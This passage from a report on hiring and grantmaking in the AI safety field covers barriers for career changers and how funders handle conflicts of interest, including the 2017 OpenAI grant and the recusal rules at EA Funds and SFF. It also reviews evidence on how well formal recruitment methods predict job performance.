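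Rejected candidates could learn some of this from feedback, but many get little or none. Seven interviewees saw better feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities to improve. The reasons organizations did give were sometimes so cautious that candidates couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. Rejected candidates who have a friend at the organization can ask that friend what happened.

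Employers don't get much feedback from candidates either. One interviewee kept quiet about problems with a hiring process because the organization might later act as a reference and was in close contact with others the interviewee might apply to. In a dense network, other employers may hear about a complaint before the candidate applies to them. A neutral intermediary could perhaps collect candidates' comments and pass them on without names. At least one organization gives candidates feedback with little effort by sending everyone rejected at the same stage a summary of the common reasons.

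Seven of the 18 career changers came to feel they could no longer keep trying. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it. Some of these projects may prove valuable, but a person who is good at running an established organization is not necessarily a good founder.

### Mission alignment and familiarity with the field

Mission alignment, or commitment to an organization's purpose, is different from familiarity with the field's people, ideas and vocabulary. The two often go together, because people who care about a problem tend to read about it and meet others who care. But an employer who treats familiarity as proof of commitment will reject some committed candidates who are unfamiliar with the field and hire some who know the field but aren't committed.

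An accountant who has worried about AI since her children were born, and who would take a large pay cut to help, may have read two books on the subject and never heard of LessWrong. She is strongly aligned with the mission but unfamiliar with the field. A recent graduate who has been to six conferences and can summarize every major argument about AI risk may mainly want to work somewhere his friends admire. He would easily beat her on the questions the interviewees described.

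Some employers in the pair's earlier interviews thought alignment mattered most, because a new employee can learn about the field but is unlikely to develop a commitment she doesn't have. Others put professional skill first. They argued that people who apply to an AI safety nonprofit, at the salaries on offer, have already shown that they care, so further screening for alignment mostly removes good candidates.

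That second argument is weaker where the pay is good or the job could lead to a better one at an AI company. Even so, both groups have reason to avoid using vocabulary as a test, since those who put alignment first need a better measure of it and those who put skill first don't need this one. An interviewer could ask what a candidate has already done or given up because of her concern about AI, although this would favour people who can afford to give things up. He could also send her a short paper beforehand and ask her to discuss it, which would show how she thinks about the problem even if she is new to it.

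Some organizations look for a third quality, comfort with their way of working. AI safety organizations often expect staff to explain their reasoning in great detail, question convention and judge everything by its cost-effectiveness. A committed and knowledgeable person might still dislike this. Employers can reasonably care about it, but a day of working together would test it much better than a question about conferences.

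### Geography, age, money and profession

Living far from the field's centres makes it harder to meet people and take part in recruitment. One career changer pointed out that multi-day, in-person work tests are difficult for people who need a visa or can't leave their current job. Distance also makes a person's record harder to interpret. One of the two professionals behind the interviews had run operations for small companies in several former Soviet countries. People in the EA community did not recognize the companies or the university, and successful experience there did not translate directly into running a nonprofit in Britain or the United States.

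The field is also young. One participant in the earlier interviews said that colleagues in AI safety were, on average, much younger than in any other sector the participant had worked in. Several participants wanted more senior staff with experience of business and government, so the cause probably isn't that employers dislike older people. But a network that grew partly out of student groups contains few people in their fifties, and the usual routes in suit people with few commitments. The MATS stipend, for example, is equivalent to about $65,000 a year and ends after three months with no guarantee of a job. That may attract a recent graduate, but it is a large pay cut for a senior manager with a mortgage.

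People without savings can be left out at any age. Most of the career changers interviewed described spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One spent nights and weekends building tools for testing AI models without pay. At least three gave up secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three said they could afford to make the change but knew others who couldn't. Three interviewees had received a grant for career changers or found a paid fellowship, but one person who made the move successfully said the grants were hard to understand from outside.

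Newcomers often first work with someone in the field on an unpaid project, and that person may later refer them for a job. Someone who needs her evenings for paid work misses that chance at a referral, however good she is.

Whole professions can also acquire a bad reputation. One reader of the interviews, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety jobs in general. The reader objected that public health staff constantly make decisions about new problems with very little information, which sounds much like AI safety. The reader also complained that many employers ask for start-up experience when people can learn the same skills elsewhere. An organization with a few former public health officials on staff would be less likely to believe the stereotype,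 but it may never hire any.

One way round this is to test people from every background on the same basic skills. An interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme open to graduates in any subject. Candidates took one national test of their ability to write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and work with others. Every federal agency recognized the result, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no central employer to run such a scheme, so many small organizations would have to agree on what to test and trust the results.

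### Is knowing the field a real requirement?

Employers can reply that they ask about the field because the work requires knowledge of it. A research manager has to notice when a project isn't making progress, and someone who doesn't understand the research may not notice for months. A fieldbuilder who knows nobody can't introduce people to each other. A group of nine may have no one with time to explain the background to a new colleague. On this view, employers prefer insiders because insiders can start work right away, not because they are friends.

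Strong outside experience doesn't guarantee success. One organization reported that candidates with impressive operations careers had done surprisingly badly in work trials. In the same trials, a candidate whose background looked less suitable did very well, because they worked carefully, prioritized well and used independent judgement. This is evidence against judging people by their CVs, whether those list a famous company or an AI safety fellowship.

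People disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn what the job requires. Several participants in the earlier interviews thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement and useful relationships with outside institutions take years to develop. One described a senior person with no experience of AI safety who came in to handle relations with institutions, knew enough within weeks, and went on to make the organization much more effective.

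Others disagreed, particularly about research managers. One participant argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. Another thought such a manager would pick up the background in weeks and that seniority mattered more. No one has tested this by tracking new hires with and without that background, and a single successful outsider is easy to remember. Organizations whose outside hires failed may have been less willing to talk about it.

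The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of knowledge. A newcomer can probably learn the main arguments about AI risk, the names of the organizations and the jargon in a month or two of reading and conversation. It takes much longer to learn to judge whether a research result is important, or to get to the point where 50 people in the field will trust you with confidential information. A finance manager needs mostly the first kind of knowledge, while a grantmaker or fieldbuilder may need a good deal of the second. Employers could therefore require knowledge of the field for some jobs and not others, instead of asking every candidate which events she has attended.

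Hiring insiders also has drawbacks. One participant described researchers who ran operations with no background in it and made decisions that others had to correct. Another had seen researchers become managers out of a sense of duty and learn to lead people on the job. These problems are less visible than an outsider's mistakes in her first month, because colleagues may blame them on the pressures of a small organization. The participant with the most direct hiring experience thought the best sign of a good operations candidate was experience at a nonprofit in any field, because such a person would already understand grants and compliance.

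The people interviewed also disagreed about whether the field will open up on its own. Some expected it to attract older and more varied staff as it grows and becomes better known. Others thought that referrals would keep bringing in the same kinds of people. Much depends on whom the newcomers recommend. If an administrator from a health ministry suggests her former colleagues and her employer takes the suggestions seriously, others will follow her, as workers did between workplaces in Stockholm. But if she had to spend two years going to the right events to get hired, she may mostly recommend people she met there.

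## How do funders handle grants to people they know?

The AI safety funders that have published their rules allow grants to people their staff know. Staff must tell their colleagues about the tie, and the funder then decides whether they can still investigate, argue for or vote on the grant. Funders disagree mostly about how much to limit these staff members' involvement and whether to disclose the tie publicly.

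### Why conflicts of interest are so common

A conflict of interest is a personal or financial tie that could sway a professional decision, or appear to. Such ties are hard to avoid in AI safety, which has only a few dozen grantmakers and one dominant funder, Coefficient Giving. A researcher may have only two or three funders to choose from, and may know people at all of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that Coefficient Giving also turns down whole types of project because of constraints on its own position. This leaves some applicants with even fewer options.

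Grantmakers often come from the field they fund. One who works on AI governance told Zurek that foundations usually have to choose between inexperienced people who share their goals and experienced people from outside the community, and that the outsiders don't always work out. Foundations therefore often prefer to hire someone young and let them learn. Such a recruit probably has friends and former colleagues who will soon apply for grants. Who becomes a grantmaker can also depend on contacts. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds linked to effective altruism, chose some of its managers privately. A commenter under *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* asked it to consider public applications in future, because suitable people might not know anyone who could nominate them.

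Even in a small fund, these ties can affect most applications. If a fund has five managers, each with close ties to 20% of applicants, and those ties are independent of one another, about 67% of applications will come from someone at least one manager is close to. A ban on funding anyone a manager knows well would exclude about two thirds of applicants. If conflicted managers stepped aside instead, all five would have to do so for only about one in 3,000 applications.

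Stepping aside weakens a review more when few of the managers can judge the proposal. If only two of the five understand a technical project, and each has an independent 50% chance of being close to the applicant because they work on the same problem, both will have to step aside for a quarter of such projects.

Knowing people also helps grantmakers assess applicants. Applicants have good reasons to exaggerate, and someone asking for six months' salary may have no accounts or finished projects to show. Grantmakers therefore ask people who have worked with the applicant for their opinion. At EA Funds, managers have usually sent these referees a version of the application prepared for sharing.

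Funders can sometimes assess applicants without relying on personal contacts. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, Hutchinson describes assessing a therapist for a grant, though she had never evaluated one before. She asked how the therapist would handle a few typical problems, and they talked them through. This worked surprisingly well. Hutchinson had seen several therapists herself, so she had some idea of what good work looked like. A grantmaker with no experience of a subject would find such a conversation much harder to judge.

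### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was far more than it had recommended for any other group working on risks from AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not the money.

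Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant to OpenAI ended with a short section on relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy also described how it made the decision. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. Its staff visited OpenAI's office, spoke to the leadership, and consulted Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and several other organizations, including AI labs and safety groups. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote the summary, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

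Open Philanthropy did not say in the write-up whether Karnofsky had stepped back from any part of the decision, or whether the two advisors who worked at OpenAI had advised on it. The advisors' involvement matters because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the organizations most worth getting close to. The consultations with other organizations may have been an independent check, but an outsider can't tell how much they influenced the decision.

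Open Philanthropy also treated existing informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, since they would make it easier to communicate. This is plausible, because a funder that wants to influence a company's approach to safety will probably get further if the people there already trust it. But relationships that are a reason to make a grant can also be a reason to doubt the funder's judgement of it.

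Early criticism of the grant was about strategy. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described it as the purchase of a board seat and suspected that OpenAI was drawing attention and money away from work on controlling superintelligent AI. His objection did not depend on personal relationships between people at the two organizations.

In a later EA Forum discussion of these ties, someone suggested that Open Philanthropy seriously reconsider its policy on conflicts of interest. One participant pointed out that some other foundations require conflicted staff to recuse themselves from the decision, while Open Philanthropy did not. The participant also noted that Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, and that both Amodeis had become vice presidents at OpenAI after the grant before leaving to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor whose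 giving Open Philanthropy advised.

None of this shows that the grant caused the promotions, or that Karnofsky supported it for his family's sake. Disclosing a tie doesn't mean the grant was bad, and a funder that publishes its ties shouldn't look worse than one that hides them. But the later events do show that a tie can become more important after the grant is paid, too late for a one-time disclosure to include.

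Judging the grant itself requires knowing what the partnership achieved. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one if it considered renewing the grant after three years. It intended to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, which would be the right questions even if the funder and grantee had no personal ties.

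### From public disclosure to internal checks

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI write-up, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. It also removed most earlier disclosures from its website, keeping a few that had already been discussed elsewhere or that helped explain a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says the organization did this because its views on what was important to share had changed and because some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Grant investigators still had to tell the people who approved grants about relevant relationships. Open Philanthropy refused to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it would then miss "some of our best chances at impact".

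Internal disclosure helps the person approving a grant. If she knows that the investigator shares a house with the applicant, she can ask harder questions or send the application to someone else. But she may know the applicant too, and outsiders can't find out whether she acted on the disclosure.

In a 2020 discussion about another fund's rules, one participant said that Open Philanthropy's decision to stop publishing its ties to grantees made them trust its work significantly less, because any given grant might be biased. The same person accepted that Open Philanthropy had less need for public disclosure than a fund that collects donations from the public. It mostly advised a very small number of donors, who could presumably ask for private details. Someone who gives $500 to a public fund has to rely on what it publishes. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant,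 who won't hear about the successful applicant's friends either way.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since published more about how it handles disclosures. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, as of June 2026, each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews it and recommends what to do. For a mild conflict, the investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. For a more serious one, Coefficient Giving may bring in an independent reviewer or require the investigator to recuse themselves.

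The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how great the real or apparent risk of bias is, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The last condition is realistic, but it could make the protection weakest in small fields, where the only reviewer who understands the work is likely to know everyone doing it.

The published summary doesn't mention housemates, which is surprising given how many people in the field share houses. Housemates would have to come under a general category for other interests. Staff have good reason to declare doubtful cases, because Coefficient Giving promises never to hold excessive disclosure against them and may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

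Coefficient Giving's rules also now discourage staff from sitting on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* from 2025 had no section on this. A board member owes loyalty to the organization and may have to keep its secrets, which is awkward for someone who also has to judge whether it deserves more money. Coefficient Giving suggests that staff instead attend board meetings as observers or give the organization detailed feedback. It still allows board service under certain conditions, so an arrangement like Karnofsky's would be possible but would go against the general advice.

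### The argument over recusal

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, started in 2017 and made many small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers mostly had other jobs in the field, so they often knew the applicants. In February 2020 one of them, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy for comment in *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020). The draft was unusually specific about private life.

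| Tie between the manager and the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Friends who don't live together | No need to disclose |
| Close friends who spend about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group | Disclose, but no recusal |
| Housemates | Disclose publicly if the manager takes part and the fund makes the grant |
| A substantial romance that ended more than a year ago | Disclose publicly if the manager takes part and the fund makes the grant |
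| A current romance, or one that ended within the past year | Enough reason for recusal |
| Close family | Enough reason for recusal |

The draft also encouraged managers to consider disclosing feelings that could harm an applicant, such as resentment from an old quarrel, and any competition between the applicant's project and one of the manager's own. Rules about favouritism can easily overlook these conflicts. Because the field has so few funders, one manager's grudge might hurt an applicant more than another manager's friendship would help.

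Habryka wanted concrete rules because more than half of the conflicts of interest he had seen lead to abuses of power had come from romantic relationships. The general policies of the organizations involved had done almost nothing about these conflicts. Others worried that references to dating and drug use would put donors off, and that applicants would stay away if a grant might make their past relationships public. One commenter pointed out that if the rules define a close friendship, a manager who doesn't disclose one is publicly telling a friend that they aren't close.

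The longest argument was about whether recusal should be compulsory for managers who were close friends or active collaborators of an applicant, as one critic thought. Habryka replied that only one or two managers usually knew enough to assess a given project, and that the whole group could spend no more than about an hour on it. If the managers who knew the project withdrew, either the grant would probably fail or the others would have to take their word for it, and the others' votes would make the decision look more independent than it was. He also thought strict recusal would discourage grantmakers from getting to know promising projects.

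His opponents thought a recused manager could still tell the others what she knew, and that her absence would force them to investigate more carefully. Several commenters on *Request for Feedback* also doubted that the existing managers could vote fairly. One could not imagine being objective about funding a housemate or former partner, particularly one who badly needed the money. Another replied that chief executives often decide sensibly whether to dismiss people they are close to. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a company usually suffers visibly when its chief executive keeps a colleague who does poor work. A grantmaker who funds a friend who does poor work is spending someone else's money and may never find out what better use there was for it.

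Recusal stops a conflicted person from voting, but colleagues still know the applicant is that person's partner and may not want to disappoint their colleague. Recusal can also leave good projects unfunded. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a grants programme for projects in many fields, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) mentions complicated conflicts of interest among the reasons for turning down good ideas, but doesn't say how many were turned down for that reason.

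One commenter on the draft suggested having someone else decide how to handle a conflict of interest, as the Australian Public Service does. Officials there declare the conflict to the head of the agency or a senior manager, who decides what to do and keeps a private record in case anyone complains. This protects people's privacy better than publishing the conflict, and nobody decides their own case. Habryka was wary of adding another board whose members would have little time and no stake in the result. But the Australian system needs only one manager and, in the commenter's view, might take a single exchange of emails.

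EA Funds later adopted an interim policy closer to what the critics wanted. By default, a manager with a close friend, partner or housemate among the applicants would neither discuss the grant nor vote on it, and would give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. Colleagues could still ask the manager for information, as they might ask any referee. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, the fund would let a conflicted manager evaluate the grant, but only after the fund's senior staff had discussed the case.

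The interim policy gave the example of an AI safety researcher whose housemate was the only manager who understood the work. The fund might still make that grant after careful discussion. The policy didn't require managers to publish their conflicts or recusals, so donors would have had more protection from biased votes than under Habryka's draft, but less information to check for bias themselves.

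### Spreading the decision among several people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies less on agreement within a committee. It recruits several "recommenders" to study the applications. Each estimates how much good the first dollar given to an applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit of each additional dollar would fall as the grant grew. The funder then decides how much to trust each recommender. In an earlier round that gave away $9.6 million, software used the recommenders' estimates to simulate them taking turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant they thought could use it best, until the money ran out.

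Recommenders in that round declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core of the process has stayed the same, apart from a new preliminary evaluation.

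Recusal is less of a problem in SFF's system because an applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender. If the recommender who knows her best has to withdraw, any of the others can still fund her. But an undeclared relationship is more dangerous for the same reason. On a five-person committee that votes by majority, a manager who wants to fund a friend must persuade two colleagues. An SFF recommender doesn't have to persuade any, although the funder can trust that recommender less and adjust the final grants.

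Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.3 million in recommended funding and names nine of the 12 recommenders. One of the six recommenders on the main panel was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was itself an applicant. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, $1,561,000 (97%) came from a separate three-person panel that did not include him. This is consistent with Soares staying out of the decision and the rest of the main panel having little enthusiasm for funding MIRI, but the figures don't show whether he stepped aside. Outsiders also can't check whether the three anonymous recommenders had ties to applicants.

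SFF also lets recommenders publicly dissociate themselves from a grant, which they did for two of the recommended grants in 2025. Other donors can then see that someone who studied the application disagreed, but not why, and the dissociation doesn't stop the grant.

A conflict rule also can't do much about general familiarity. Recusal excludes an applicant's partner from the decision, but not a group of evaluators who have all heard at conferences that the applicant is brilliant. One recommender in the $9.6 million round thought that reputations and relationships within effective altruism had strongly influenced the grants, although SFF had no formal link to the movement. The recommender listed ten things that would help an applicant get money, while saying that it shouldn't work this way. One was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest. This was one participant's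 opinion, and the same person praised the other recommenders' honesty and effort.

Outside reviewers might not have heard this, and a funder may not be able to find any. In 2026, the company that runs SFF's process set up a panel of organizations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants that might do harm as well as good. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company invited organizations that it trusted and had already worked with or recommended for funding. The panel's opinions are not binding. Four organizations agreed to be named, and five others take part anonymously.

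The panel's purpose is to assess risks, not to resolve conflicts of interest, but it shows how hard it is to find outsiders who know enough. Three of the four named organizations received funding recommendations in SFF's 2025 round, including $919,000 for FAR AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. Organizations like these understand the subject but may compete with an applicant for staff or money. A reviewer from another field would have fewer ties but might not be able to tell whether a technical plan made sense.

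### Regranting

Some funders give individuals a budget and let them choose the grants, which is called regranting. A regrantor at a university in Prague may hear about a student who needs $8,000 for computing long before a foundation in San Francisco would, and can send the money without waiting for a committee. SFF's version, called speculation grants, gives volunteers budgets to make quick grants between the main rounds. About $6.2 million of the funding SFF recommended in 2025 had already gone out this way.

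Habryka launched a larger platform in 2026. Funders there can choose projects themselves or follow the advice of evaluators, and they can invite anyone to become a "direct grantor" with a budget to spend immediately (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. He selects most of the evaluators, although funders can bring their own. Evaluators normally receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2 million earns $40,000.

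The platform tests a direct grantor's judgement against the decisions of the next main round. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and that round also decides to fund it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who keeps funding friends whose projects nobody else thinks are worth funding will therefore run out of money. But the test won't catch favouritism that the evaluators share, because if they also know and like the friend, they may well approve the project and the grantor will get the money back.

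Recusal makes little sense for regrantors, because funders choose them for the people they know. Who checks the grant matters more. On Lightcone Commons, funders can review each grant personally, ask the platform's staff to go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. Habryka set out no general rule on personal ties when he announced the platform, and no participant can veto another's grant. By default, funders and other evaluators can see an evaluator's rankings, so anyone among them who knows about a tie can point it out. Applicants and the public don't have the same access.

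Several of the first evaluators also had their own projects in the field, including Soares, Habryka himself and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's managers decided in 2026 to close it. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), up to three quarters of the remaining money will go to projects chosen under the managers' oversight, mainly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka was helping to run both the fund and the platform, so Lightcone agreed to waive its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The usual 5% fee on the fund's contribution of about $2 million would have been about $100,000.

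Waiving the fee removes a financial benefit, which neither disclosure nor recusal would have done. The choice of platform still isn't fully independent, because a new platform also gains from having a well-known fund take part. The managers defended the arrangement by arguing that donors had trusted their judgement in particular, and that they would still use it to allocate the money. This is a good reason to keep the same managers involved, but they could presumably have made the grants without this platform.

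Conflict rules and regranting also do little for applicants whom no grantmaker knows. The old fund's remaining money will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from anyone at any time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) predicts that a meaningful share of the fund's best grants will be for projects its staff wouldn't have known to ask for. That is a forecast, but open applications at least let strangers be considered without an introduction.

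### Should people with conflicts still be heard?

Hutchinson advises listening to people with conflicts of interest but giving their views less weight. This is harder to do in grantmaking than in hiring. A person with a conflict is usually a referee in hiring, and the employer makes the decision. In grantmaking, she may also sit on the committee and influence the result through both her vote and what she tells the other members.

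In a hypothetical example, five fund managers score a proposal out of ten, and the fund supports it if the average is at least 6. Four of them give it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth is a close friend of the applicant and gives it 9. If all the votes count equally, the average is 6 and the applicant gets the grant. If the friend's vote counts half, the average falls to about 5.7, and if she doesn't vote, it falls to 5.25, so the fund rejects the proposal in both cases.

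But if she speaks first and persuades each of the others to raise their score by one point, they will average 6.25 without her vote, and the applicant will get the money. This is a good result if she told them something true and important, such as that he finished a similar project alone in three months, but a bad one if she only passed on her enthusiasm. Reducing the weight of her vote makes no difference in either case, so the fund also needs to consider how it uses her information.

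It would help if a grantmaker who knows the applicant separated facts that others can check from her overall opinion. She could write down what the applicant has done and how she knows it, and leave the judgement to colleagues, who would score the proposal before reading her note and then see how much it changed their minds. The interim policy at EA Funds came close to this by letting recused managers answer questions but not vote.

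Discounting managers' opinions is harder when several of them know the applicant, because their opinions may not be independent. Habryka considered adding a discount to his draft and having the other managers judge how strong each conflict was, but he worried that it would be too detailed and need constant revision. When a grant's only strong supporters had a weak conflict of interest, the fund usually still took their votes into account, but it also looked for more references and other outside evidence.

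Funders could better estimate the right discount by recording each decision with and without the conflicted person's vote, and later comparing how the grants turned out. Some don't collect the information this requires. According to its March 2026 guidance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't follow what grantees do after a grant, although the organization that pays out the money may ask for reports. No funder seems to have published a comparison of grants with and without a personal tie.

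Hutchinson is most clearly right when only one or two people understand the work, because a committee that refuses to hear from them may just be guessing. She is also right that funders usually don't need to ban all opinions from people who know the applicant. But her argument supports hearing those opinions more strongly than letting the people who give them vote. If an applicant wants $50,000 to run a student conference, plenty of people can judge the plan, so a friend on the committee can easily step aside. If the money is for obscure mathematics that only the friend understands, the fund will have to rely partly on the friend's opinion, and should at least ask someone else to check whatever can be checked.

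## Do formal recruitment processes work better?

In a formal recruitment process, the employer gives all applicants the same tasks and scores their work against criteria chosen in advance. This makes it harder for a director to favour someone because a friend praised them. Research across many industries suggests that the better formal methods predict job performance moderately well, and much better than a casual interview. But nobody seems to have tested whether these methods find better staff for AI safety organizations than a trusted colleague's recommendation does. Employers who use them can also only choose among the people who apply.

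Two organizations linked to effective altruism have published unusually detailed accounts of their hiring rounds. Both tried hard to judge applicants fairly but still found that their existing networks were the best source of strong candidates.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts who could work on many subjects, from evaluating its past grants to questioning how it chose its causes. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how the organization hired five people.

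Applicants to Open Philanthropy first sent in a résumé. Those who passed that screen took three paid work tests remotely and then had an interview. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a three-month trial in person, and 12 took part. They received a salary, health insurance and help with housing, plus three months' severance pay if they didn't get an offer. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, as well as a fifth person who did so well on the work tests that it skipped the trial.

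Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had found the advert through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks. None had come from cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought that 26% of the 58, and three of the five people hired, might not have applied without encouragement from staff.

These figures don't show that insiders were better candidates, because Muehlhauser doesn't say how the other applicants had heard about the job. Suppose 1,000 people applied. If 900 came through the same networks, then about 6% of both insiders and outsiders reached the top 58, and knowing people made no difference. If only 500 came through the networks, about 10% of insiders and 1% of outsiders did.

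Muehlhauser does compare all applicants with the top group on one other characteristic, visa status. About 40% of all applicants needed a visa to work in the United States, but only 30% of the best 58 did, so applicants who didn't need one were about one and a half times as likely to reach the top group. The same two figures for network sources would have shown whether applicants from those sources were also more likely to reach it.

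One of the tests may also have favoured insiders. It was new and imitated the evaluation of a possible grant. Muehlhauser thought it gave some evidence of who would suit the job but may have "unduly rewarded past familiarity with particular ideas". The hiring team had expected this problem but had no time to develop a better test. The other tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. They seemed fairer and more reliable, but less like the actual work.

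It is hard to say how much of that familiarity the job required. Muehlhauser advised future applicants to learn the basic concepts of effective altruism, make rough numerical estimates and practise judging how confident they should be. An analyst at Open Philanthropy would use all of these skills, and someone who had spent two years in a local EA group would already have practised most of them.

Open Philanthropy's graders marked the work tests without knowing who had written them, and its staff made a special effort to contact people from under-represented groups. The applicant pool was still less diverse than the organization had hoped. Blind grading can stop a grader from marking down a woman's test because of her name, but it doesn't help women who never saw the advert.

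The three-month trial was less informative than one might expect. In most cases the hiring team couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months in, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could find out much earlier than four to six weeks into any trial. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so trialists had no finished examples to copy and weren't sure how staff would judge them. They also found the programme more stressful than its organizers had realized. Open Philanthropy decided not to run another trial on that scale soon.

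Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the long process had put off fewer good people than he had feared. This is only partly reassuring, because the figure excludes people who read about a three-month trial and never applied. More than 100 applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Muehlhauser suspected that several of those rejected could have excelled, but Open Philanthropy had no quick way to identify them and no materials to train them.

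### The Effective Altruism Foundation's round

The Effective Altruism Foundation took even more precautions against bias in a much smaller round, for one research analyst and one operations analyst. It received 66 applications in two weeks. Two staff members scored each applicant's answers to 13 questions without seeing names. They marked everyone's answer to one question before moving on to the next, and shuffled the applicants each time, so that a strong answer to one question wouldn't make them more generous in scoring the same applicant's next answer.

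They combined these marks with a score for the CV and a 40-minute test of abstract reasoning, and looked at the names only after deciding who should go through. At that point they could add people to the list but not remove anyone, and they added nobody. The remaining candidates took work tests, which the potential supervisor also marked blind, and then had two structured interviews. Four people reached a trial week. The foundation offered jobs to two of them and a longer trial to a third.

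The staff did all this scoring partly because they expected to know some of the applicants already. They worried that their existing opinions, good or bad, would affect their judgement in ways they couldn't correct for. An AI safety organization whose staff have met half the shortlist at conferences has the same problem.

Blind scoring didn't remove the advantage of being known, because much of that advantage came before the scoring. The foundation found its most promising candidates through the online EA community and by approaching people in its own network and those of two other EA organizations. It had to persuade two of the four finalists to apply, because they doubted they were good enough. A stranger with the same doubts would probably not have applied.

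The foundation's round took about 400 staff hours, or 200 per job offer. The effective-giving group's open round took only about 53 hours per hire, even though it had more than six times as many applicants. The foundation spent some of its 400 hours designing the process, and expected the next round to take about 250.

The effect of the precautions is unclear. The proportion of women stayed fairly constant from stage to stage, but the foundation had no unblinded round to compare this with. Someone later told the staff about evidence that blinding can lead employers to hire fewer women, which could happen if recruiters who see the names make a deliberate effort to include women. The foundation accepted this evidence as a reason against blinding, but still expected to keep it.

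The foundation's scores also disagreed between stages. Among operations candidates, first-stage results had a correlation of 0.57 with work test results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among research candidates the correlation was −0.06, so first-stage results didn't predict work test results. But only about nine research candidates and seven operations candidates reached the work test, so either figure could be due to chance. The foundation also hired too few people to tell which scores predicted good work on the job.

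### Which methods predict good work?

Psychologists who study hiring get around this problem by combining results from many employers. They describe each method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. A coefficient of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they rank people perfectly.

For more than 20 years the standard list of these coefficients came from a 1998 paper by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that most of the figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If a company hires only people who did well on a test, its staff will all have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict less than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the coefficient upwards. But about 80%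 of the studies had tested existing employees whom the company had hired in some other way. These employees' scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the coefficients needed little or no adjustment, but earlier researchers had still applied the large one.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new estimates side by side. The last column of this table converts the new estimates into something easier to picture, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

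| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | How often the higher scorer of two candidates does the job better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

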